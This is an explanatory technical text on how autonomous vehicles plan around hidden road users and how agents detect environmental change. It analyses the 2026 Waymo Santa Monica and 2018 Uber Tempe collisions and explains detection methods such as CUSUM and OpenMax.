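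The formula also does not prevent a pedestrian from walking into the side of the car. At 6.3 m/s, a car 4.5 m long takes 0.7 seconds to pass a given point, which is ample time for this to happen. No speed limit can rule it out, because people can walk into a stationary car. The formula also ignores the time brakes take to reach full force and the effect of wet roads. If rain reduces a to 4 m/s², the limit for the walker falls from 6.3 to 3.6 m/s. The formula also treats a light touch and a fatal impact as equally bad.

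### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who came out from between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the collision in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign by an elementary school. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). It braked but struck her near its right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before.

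Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That comparison measures how quickly the car responded once the girl appeared and doesn't address whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a lower speed would have mattered. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, in the same distance. At 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, the car would probably have stopped before reaching her.

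The speed formula supports the same conclusion, since 17 mph is above the 14 mph limit it gives for a pedestrian who crosses a 1.5 m gap at 2 m/s. But neither account gives the width of the gap or the girl's speed, so the formula can't show what speed would have been safe.

### Using past and future views

A planner that discards earlier observations in every cycle is more cautious than it needs to be. In another simulation by Orzechowski and colleagues, a passing vehicle hid a lane that the car had partly seen moments before. Because the planner did not use that earlier observation, it slowed the car more than necessary.

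Suppose the car has seen that a lane is empty for 40 m when a bus blocks its view. One second later, a vehicle entering from the far end at up to 15.4 m/s can have travelled at most 15.4 m into that stretch, so the nearest 24.6 m must still be empty. A planner without a memory would have to allow for a vehicle right behind the bus. The planner by Nyberg and colleagues does this kind of tracking. In each cycle, it expands the set of places where a hidden road user could be, then removes the places that the car can now see are empty.

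The planner can also account for what the car will see later. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, argue that avoiding the whole reachable set is often too cautious, because the set grows quickly and the car will have more information before it must commit. For example, a driver who wants to overtake a truck edges out to look and pulls back in if something is coming. Zhang and Fisac model this as a game against a hidden pursuer that is trying to cause a collision. The pursuer can win only if it stays unseen until it reaches a position from which the car can no longer escape.

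Nyberg and colleagues build a tree of possible trajectories and keep a branch only if it meets two conditions. The "hope" condition is that the car avoids the traffic it can see, if that traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. The "prepare" condition guarantees that, at the end of the branch, the car can still brake to a stop without hitting anything that could be there under the assumed limits. The planner then picks the remaining branch with the lowest cost in the hopeful case, which is what will probably happen. Cost measures jerkiness and departure from the desired speed.

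They tested the planner on a simulated car approaching the crest of a hill with a target speed of 15 m/s. Near the crest, the car's view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 25.5 m, so the car has to slow to about 11 m/s to be able to stop within its view. They compared three versions:

| Planner | Stationary vehicle behind the crest | Empty road |
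|---|---|---|
| Considers only visible traffic | Fails to stop in time | Keeps close to its target speed |
| The same, with a safety filter for hidden traffic | Brakes hard and just stops in time | Brakes hard, then accelerates until the filter intervenes again |
| Plans ahead for hidden traffic | Slows early and stops in time | Slows early, with no emergency braking |

Planning ahead made the ride smoother, but the filter alone was enough to prevent the collision. The test used a single lane and assumed perfect perception, so it provides little evidence of how well the planner would perform at a busy junction.

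### A filter for any controller

Developers who don't want to replace their planner can add a filter between it and the vehicle. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works with any controller. At each update, the filter simulates a backup manoeuvre and checks that it avoids the area a hidden obstacle could reach. It calculates this area by expanding each hidden region in all directions by the obstacle's maximum speed multiplied by the time elapsed.

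The filter is based on a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more when the robot is safe. It passes on the controller's command if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin may therefore shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as the margin runs out. If the command breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest one that does not. The filter applies the rule at every point along the backup manoeuvre, because a robot can be clear of a hidden obstacle now and still be unable to avoid it in a second's time.

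Kim and colleagues ran 100 random simulations at each of several obstacle densities. A run succeeded if the robot finished its route without colliding and the controller never ran out of permitted commands. At the highest densities, the success rate was 86% for a robot with limited steering among 30 obstacles, and 70% for one with limited acceleration among 50. These were the best results among methods that enforced all their constraints. Each update took 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 187 for the methods that planned whole trajectories. Kim and colleagues also tested two small wheeled robots, one of them behind a wall. The robots collided when the filter considered only visible obstacles, but with the new filter, the robot steered away from the hidden area and reached its goal.

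Kim and colleagues also proved that the filter avoids every hidden obstacle that moves as predicted, but its failure rate was still 30%. The proof assumes that the robot still has a valid backup manoeuvre each time a new view changes the hidden regions, and a crowd of moving obstacles can leave it without one. The program also checks only a sample of the instants in the manoeuvre, while the proof covers all of them.

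### Accepting a small risk

A car that must guarantee safety against every possible hidden road user can end up unable to move. The speed formula gives a limit of zero for a runner at 5 m/s. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023) note that hard constraints can stop a planner from finding any way forward when much of the scene is hidden. Their planner instead weighs the risk from hidden road users against progress.

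Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, keep a constraint but allow some risk, requiring

P(no collision) ≥ 1 − ε

over a chosen period. Their program first simulates many runs from each combination of position and speed to estimate the probability of safety. When the car is on the road and this probability falls below 1 − ε, the car must accelerate or brake in whichever way raises it again.

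They tested this in a driving simulator, with pedestrians who walked out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s. The table gives the share of 50 runs without a collision and the average travel time. One comparison method brakes whenever there is any estimated risk, and the other plans around the reachable sets of hidden pedestrians.

| Start | Risk limit | Brake at any risk | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
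| 180 m away at 2 m/s | 0.98 in 26.9 s | 1.00 in 55.5 s | 0.94 in 38.3 s |
| 120 m away at 6 m/s | 0.98 in 23.5 s | 0.98 in 31.4 s | 0.90 in 29.2 s |
| 60 m away at 2 m/s | 1.00 in 11.2 s | 0.98 in 22.6 s | 0.82 in 27.5 s |

The risk limit clearly saved time, but its effect on safety is less certain because the difference between 0.98 and 1.00 is one collision in 50 runs. The planner that used reachable sets did worst, even though it is designed to avoid every collision. Wang and colleagues attribute its collisions to an inaccurate model of how the car moves, so its guarantee failed because of an assumption about the car rather than the pedestrians.

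A probabilistic guarantee is limited because it depends on how often people appear and how they behave. In these tests, a pedestrian emerged about every six seconds, and the program based its estimates on the same pedestrian model that the tests used. A designer would need good data to set these figures for a real street, and such data would be scarcest for rare events such as a child running out. A reachable set, by contrast, needs only an upper limit on speed. Orzechowski and colleagues accept that probabilistic methods give a comfortable ride and good traffic flow, but object that these methods cannot guarantee safety.

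A planner could combine the two approaches by using probabilities to decide how early to slow down, while still rejecting any trajectory that leaves no safe stop. As a step in this direction, Nyberg and colleagues propose replacing their single optimistic prediction with several weighted by probability.

### What counts as the car's fault

Several of these guarantees cover only collisions that would be the car's fault. Orzechowski and colleagues exclude hidden vehicles in lanes without right of way, vehicles approaching from behind in the car's own lane, and drivers going far above the speed limit. They draw on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of blame in traffic. Nyberg and colleagues likewise aim to avoid collisions with hidden road users who obey the rules, although they add that everyone on the road has a duty of care regardless of right of way.

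If a planner ignores road users without right of way because they would be to blame for a crash, the car drives as though they did not exist. This repeats the closed-world assumption on legal grounds, even though blame is a sensible basis for deciding who pays after a crash.

In the Santa Monica collision, the girl crossed mid-block between queuing vehicles. A planner that models hidden road users only in lanes would not have allowed for her. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around. By that standard, the car could be at fault for its speed even if the girl had no right of way and the car braked perfectly. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

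A designer could meet such a standard by adjusting the limits to the surroundings. Near a school, the planner might allow for a child running out at 4 m/s from any gap between vehicles. With 2.5 m of clearance, the formula would then give a maximum vehicle speed of about 4.6 m/s (10 mph), which is slow but practical for a short stretch of road.

### The limits that remain closed

Each of these methods replaces "nobody is there" with "anyone there stays within these limits". The limits are a closed list, and events can fall outside it:

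| Limit | Example | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 110% of the speed limit (Orzechowski and colleagues) | A driver at twice the limit |
| Direction | No reversing (Orzechowski and colleagues) | A van backing out of a drive |
| Entry points | Lanes on the map (Orzechowski and colleagues) | A child between queuing cars |
| Size | A fixed safety radius around each obstacle (Kim and colleagues) | A person carrying a long ladder |
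| Types | Vehicles and pedestrians (van der Ploeg and colleagues) | A branch falling from a tree |

Most of these are assumption violations, because the model can represent them. An engineer can raise the maximum speed it assumes for hidden vehicles or add the gap between two cars as an entry point, but these changes make the vehicle drive more slowly.

A planner can cover some road users missing from its list of types, because a reachable set is just a region of the road. A dog that comes out from behind a van stays inside the set if it moves more slowly than the fastest pedestrian, even if the designers did not consider dogs. But a falling branch can land in the middle of the visible road without crossing an edge, and a planner that expects new objects only at edges cannot represent that.

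A driver hidden behind a bus often can't see the autonomous vehicle either, so may not slow down for it. Yet according to Kahn and colleagues, most planners based on game theory assume that every driver is aware of every other vehicle.

All these planners also rely on the car detecting whatever is in plain view. Nyberg and colleagues remove every position that the car sees as empty from the places where a road user might be. If the detector misses a pedestrian standing in the open, the planner removes that person's position too. They suggest treating a narrow margin of the visible area as hidden, which would help near the edges of that area but not in the middle. Even reliable detection isn't enough if the software then mispredicts what the person will do. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, the car's sensors detected a pedestrian in plain view, but the software mispredicted what she would do.

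## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and nothing blocked the view.

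### From detection to impact

The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then used the object's presumed goal and earlier positions to predict its path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label in the timeline came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

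| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, several changes | Static or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
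| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had lost a little speed by then only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

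### What the design took for granted

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

When the label changed, the software also discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her movement and usually predicted that she would stay still. This resembles a failure of the unique name assumption, since "vehicle" and "bicycle" were two names for the same woman. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would, rather than cross the road.

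The software assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the street, only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. One NTSB passage suggests the same, but in its analysis the NTSB describes software that could identify pedestrians there and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing.

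The last choice was to leave hard braking to the operator. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it slowed only gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

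Most of these failures were assumption violations, as defined earlier. The software had labels for pedestrians and bicycles and could represent a path across the road. It had no label for a person pushing a bicycle, but to brake in time, it only needed to predict that something was moving towards the car's lane.

### An unknown class with an unsafe default

Uber's designers had included a category, "other", for objects that the software could not identify. Unlike an unknown mode in spacecraft diagnosis, which predicts nothing, this category carried the assumption that the object would not move. A program can therefore have an explicit category for the unknown and still make a closed-world assumption about anything in it.

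A planner that assumed unknown objects could move at 2 m/s in any direction, as some planners do for hidden road users, would have found a possible collision with time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg had just entered the left through lane, and the car was about 74 m away in the lane to its right. The left lane was 4.1 m wide, so anything moving at 2 m/s could cross it in about two seconds.

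*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), on conflicting goals in autonomous vehicles, argues that the car had no robust strategy for resolving its sensors' inaccuracy. With no other cars on the road, slowing down to gain time would probably have been safe.

Such caution can be risky in traffic, because a car that brakes for every unidentified object may surprise the driver behind. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed unexpected braking, so these figures show only that the concern was reasonable. That concern was a reason to slow early and gently for an unknown object, which would also have reduced the need for emergency braking.

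### Whether the car could have stopped

Uber's braking limits left enough room to stop at 2.6 seconds. The car was then travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s. With a jerk of 5 m/s³, it would take 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². In that time it would cover

19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.6 m

and slow by (5 × 1.4²)/2 = 4.9 m/s, to 15.0 m/s. Stopping from there at the maximum deceleration would take another

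15.0²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16.1 m,

which makes about 42 m in all.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped 8 m short of that point. This ignores processing delay, and each tenth of a second of delay would have reduced the margin by 2 m. The stop would have been within Uber's limits, so it would not have counted as an emergency or triggered the suppression. At 1.5 seconds before impact, only about 28 m remained, and the car could no longer stop within the limits.

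By 1.2 seconds before impact, the braking limits mattered more than the suppression. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg, and if it had braked at once within the limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped from 43 mph in about 21 m, but only if the brakes had reached full force immediately.

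Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.

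### The operator, Uber and Arizona

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

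The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The board attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the operator-facing cameras.

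Two further factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department provided insufficient oversight. The state required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with an operator on board. According to IEEE Spectrum, the oversight committee that the governor set up in 2015 met only twice.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues report in *What's my role?* (2024) that prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They warn that an operator can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for outputs caused by other people's design decisions. In the Tempe crash, the software's late warning had increased the burden on the operator.

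### False assumptions or failed supervision

One could argue that the closed-world choices mattered little, because any system under development has gaps and Uber put an operator in the car to cover them. An attentive operator can respond to hazards that no designer has listed, and would probably have prevented this crash or made it less severe. On this view, the lesson is to supervise prototypes properly, since nobody can remove every false assumption before testing.

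The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The design choices account for most of the time the car then lost, and supervision does not explain why the car itself failed to slow down. Uber also assumed that the operator would be watching, although it had evidence against this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it seldom checked. It could have tested the assumption on every trip with the cameras it already had.

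Failed supervision was probably the more serious problem, because it removed the protection against every other false assumption. But the choice of defaults determined how often the car would need that protection.

The crash is weaker evidence about unanticipated novelty, because the designers knew about jaywalking but left it out of the software and relied on a person to handle it. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report.

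### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software and the way it supervised operators. Uber had planned some of these changes before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Change | Assumption that it opened |
|---|---|
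| The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes | A new label means a new object |
| A pedestrian away from a crosswalk can have the goal of crossing | People cross only at crosswalks |
| The one-second suppression is gone | A sudden hazard may be false, so braking can wait |
| The car brakes hard even if it cannot avoid the collision | The operator will deal with any collision the software cannot prevent |
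| The jerk limit is 20 m/s³ instead of 5 | Gradual braking is enough |
| Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on | Uber's own software will detect every hazard |
| Each car has two operators, and a camera sounds an alert when the driver looks away | A lone operator is always watching |

The higher jerk limit would have made a large difference even without better predictions. With maximum deceleration still at 7 m/s², it would have shortened a stop from 44.6 mph from 42 m to about 32 m. If the car had also started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, without the suppression, it would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but had tested the change only at speeds up to 25 mph. At higher speeds, the software must react to more distant objects, which may be harder to identify.

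Uber also ran its September 2018 software on a simulation of the crash. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

This result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew what the software had to recognise. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation cannot show which one made the difference. Because the software identified Herzberg correctly, the test gives little evidence of how it would respond to an object it still could not identify. The NTSB does not report whether Uber changed the default for "other", although keeping an object's history would at least let the software use the object's past movement.

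A later crash shows the limits of that remedy. In October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless Cruise car then ran over and dragged the same person. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that Cruise's software stopped tracking the pedestrian continuously 2 seconds before impact, and software can't keep a history of an object it is no longer tracking. Earlier, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide.

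Uber's published changes also do not include a rule for slowing down when an object's label keeps changing. In Tempe, the labels began to alternate nearly 4 seconds before impact, which was early evidence that none of them fit.

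## Detecting that the environment has changed

A program that counted the label changes before the Tempe crash could have raised an alarm. To detect that its environment has changed, an agent needs a signal to watch and a rule for when that signal is abnormal. Four signals are common, shown here for the hospital robot:

| Signal | A change it can reveal | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An action fails | A locked door keeps the robot out of c2 | A new shortcut, because the old route still works |
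| The model did not predict the state | A door shuts behind the robot after it has passed through | A wet floor that only slows the robot, if the model leaves out time |
| An input is unlike every known class | A cleaning machine, while it is still some distance away | A door that looks the same but now needs a badge |
| Performance falls | Anything that delays or stops enough deliveries | A hazard that has not yet caused harm |

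A drop in performance can reveal changes that nobody thought to monitor, but it is a late signal. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, warn that by the time an agent's reward drops, it may be too late to recover, and that the drop may suggest the wrong cause.

Some changes don't affect an agent's performance. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) sort changes by their effect on the best solution to a task. A barrier makes that solution longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a "delta" changes its steps but not its length. If a locked door becomes permanently unlocked, an agent may keep fetching a key it no longer needs and still succeed as often as before, with no failed actions.

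### Counting broken predictions

The simplest detector predicts the next state before each action and compares the prediction with what the agent then observes. Let ŝₜ be the predicted state, sₜ the observed state and cₜ the current run of failures:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + 1 if sₜ ≠ ŝₜ, and cₜ = 0 otherwise.

The agent raises an alarm when cₜ reaches n. A correct prediction resets the count, so an isolated wrong prediction does not trigger the alarm if n is more than 1.

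Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, built a detector of this kind into WorldCloner, an agent that learns to reach a goal in a small grid of squares. WorldCloner has a neural network that chooses actions and a symbolic world model, a set of learned rules that predict what each action does. Each rule has the form

⟨state condition, action, effect⟩,

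where the effect is the difference between the states before and after the action. The condition gives a range for each numerical feature, such as the agent's position, and a set of values for others, such as the colour of the key it holds.

WorldCloner learns the rules from experience. If an action has the effect that a rule predicts but the state lies outside the rule's range, WorldCloner widens the range. If the state is inside the range but the effect differs from the prediction, as when the agent walks into a wall, it splits the range around that state. If it can't adapt any existing rule, it adds a new one. In an empty grid, its predictions were almost perfect after about 2,000 steps.

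Once the rules and the network have settled, WorldCloner stops learning and checks its predictions. It raises an alarm in either of two cases:

- the same rule fails n times in a row;
- predictions fail on more than n consecutive visits to the same state.

Balloch tried several values and chose n = 2 as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes.

In one test, a yellow key opened a door until the environment changed and only a blue key worked. The agent predicted that the yellow key would unlock the door, tried it, and found the door still locked. This failed prediction raises an alarm, and WorldCloner starts learning again. It needs only one observation to correct the rule, and it then uses the corrected rules to simulate further attempts. The network trains on a mixture of 60% real and 40% simulated experience. In the simulated attempts, going to the door with the yellow key no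 longer earns a reward, so the agent learns to prefer other actions and eventually tries the blue key. With a larger share of simulated experience, the agent did not fully recover its performance.

Balloch compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that has no world model, and DreamerV2, which learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely on experience simulated by that model. Neither has a detector, so both kept learning throughout. The table gives the number of real steps each agent took after the change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

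| Change | WorldCloner | PPO | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 980,000 | 2,250,000 | 530,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless, which opens a shortcut | 83,000 | 139,000 | Never adapted |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly, which closes a shortcut | 1,070,000 | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 |

DreamerV2 adapted fastest to the new key, but it made 382 million policy updates to do so, compared with 1.63 million for WorldCloner.

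When the lava became harmless, WorldCloner and PPO both took more than 25,000 steps to react. The old route still worked, so they could discover the change only when small variations in their behaviour took them into the lava. DreamerV2 had not found the shortcut through the lava after 2.5 million steps, because its world model still predicted that lava was deadly and its policy learned only from those predictions. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* that an agent may never encounter a change that lies off its old route. The agent has to leave that route deliberately, since even a more sensitive detector would miss a change the agent never encounters. Leaving the route is risky if the agent can test the lava only by stepping into it.

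These tests are good evidence that an agent can recover with far fewer policy updates, but weaker evidence about detection, because Balloch does not report WorldCloner's false alarms or how soon after each change it raised an alarm. The grid is also deterministic, so a correct rule never fails by chance. A hospital robot's wheels occasionally slip, so a detection rule as sensitive as n = 2 could raise false alarms there.

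### How false alarms add up

Suppose a detector wrongly reports a change in 1% of task instances, independently of one another, and the real change comes after 40 instances. The probability that it raises no alarm before then is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so it spoils a third of the trials by reporting a change that has not happened. To keep that share down to 1%, the designer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.025% per instance, or one in 4,000. Measuring such a low rate takes many thousands of instances in which nothing has changed.

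Requiring several abnormal instances in a row is an easier way to reduce false alarms. If each instance after the change looks abnormal with probability q, the average number of instances until the n-th in a row is

(1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q)qⁿ),

or simply n if q = 1. For the same 40 instances, with a 1% chance that each looks abnormal before the change:

| Abnormal instances required in a row | Trials with a false alarm | Average wait if q = 1 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.2 |
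|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.004% | 3 | 14 | 155 |

Moving from one to two delays detection by only one instance when the change breaks every prediction. The delay is much longer when the change shows only occasionally, such as a door that sticks one time in five.

The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often come in clusters. For example, a smudge on a camera lens affects one reading after another. If one false alarm makes another 50% likely at the next instance, while the overall rate stays at 1%, false alarms still spoil about 10% of trials under a rule that requires two in a row.

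A short detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with most thresholds set so that about 5% of normal time steps would trigger an alarm. The fastest detector raised an alarm 11.1 steps after the change on average. A program that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take only about 20 steps.

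### Adding up small errors

Counting treats every prediction as right or wrong, so it can miss a long series of small errors. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up. It works in four steps:

1. Give each observation an anomaly score Aₜ, such as the size of the prediction error.
2. Subtract Ā, the average score under normal conditions.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
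4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold τ.

As a formula,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā), with an alarm when Sₜ > τ.

Suppose the robot usually takes 10 seconds to enter c2, a wet floor makes it take 12, and the threshold is 7. If the score is the travel time, the total excess over 10 seconds rises to 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the alarm comes on the fourth trip. A single trip of 16 seconds, perhaps because a visitor was in the way, would raise the total from 0 to only 6, which is too low to trigger the alarm. The robot can detect the change by timing its trips, even if it has no term for wet floors.

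Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, used this test in a detector called DEXTER+C. They aimed for false alarms in 1% of episodes rather than 1% of steps, so that false alarms would not add up within an episode. The detector computes its scores from patterns over ten time steps, such as how strongly each reading depends on the one before. In one experiment, the noise in a signal stayed equally strong, but each value began to depend on earlier ones. DEXTER+C detected this change after 20 to 28 steps, while a CUSUM test on one-step prediction errors did not detect it within the 200-step limit.

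However, in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the one-step errors revealed severe faults within three steps, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which seems sensible, although a second detector adds its own false alarms.

Subtracting only the average lets the total drift at random under normal conditions, so it will eventually cross any fixed threshold. This is a problem for an agent that runs for months. Other versions subtract slightly more than the average, which pulls the total back towards zero but also hides any change smaller than the extra amount.

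### Rejecting inputs that fit no known class

An agent can sometimes detect a new kind of object before acting on it. In open-set recognition, an image classifier may answer "unknown" instead of having to choose a known class. The simplest method rejects an input x if the classifier's highest class probability is too low:

reject x if maxⱼ P(j | x) < δ.

However, classifiers often give high probabilities to images that belong to none of their classes. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, therefore also measure how far an input is from typical members of the class. Their method, OpenMax, uses the raw class scores v₁ to v_N that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities:

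1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a probability distribution to the largest distances. This shows how far away an image must be to count as extreme.
3. For a new image, give each leading class a weight wⱼ, which is close to 1 for a typical distance and falls towards 0 for an extreme one.
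4. Reduce each class's score accordingly, and transfer what was removed to a new class 0, "unknown":

v̂ⱼ = wⱼvⱼ and v̂₀ = Σⱼ (1 − wⱼ)vⱼ.

5. Convert the new scores to probabilities, P(j) = exp(v̂ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(v̂ᵢ), and reject the image if class 0 wins or the highest probability is below δ.

Suppose the robot's camera sees a floor-cleaning machine, and its classifier gives scores of 6 for "bed", 3 for "trolley" and 1 for "person". The ordinary conversion gives "bed" a probability of 0.95. If the machine is so far from a typical bed that the weight w for "bed" is 0.3, and the other weights stay at 1, the score for "bed" falls to 1.8 and the 4.2 it lost goes to "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 0.70, and the robot rejects the image.

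Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an unknown class closely related to a known one, such as a species of shark that the network has never seen, may be too close to it for the method to reject. The method also depends entirely on appearance, so it would not have detected any change to the keys in Balloch's grid, because both keys looked the same as before.

### Whether a tuned detector works on unknown changes

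Designers can measure a detector's false alarms on ordinary data, but they can measure missed changes only for the kinds of change they already have examples of. Bendale and Boult note that this makes a fixed rejection threshold hard to set, and Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that tuning one requires at least implicit knowledge of what will change.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give evidence against tuning a detector to particular examples of novelty. They measured how far unfamiliar images lay from the classes an image classifier knew, using the internal features that best separated one set of unfamiliar images from those classes. This improved detection of that set by more than ten percentage points on average, but in the model they examined further, features chosen for one set made detection of the other sets worse.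 Tuning cannot remove some errors. Telling aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart hardly requires features that distinguish dogs from cats, and in a network trained on those three classes, a distance test on the features separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance.

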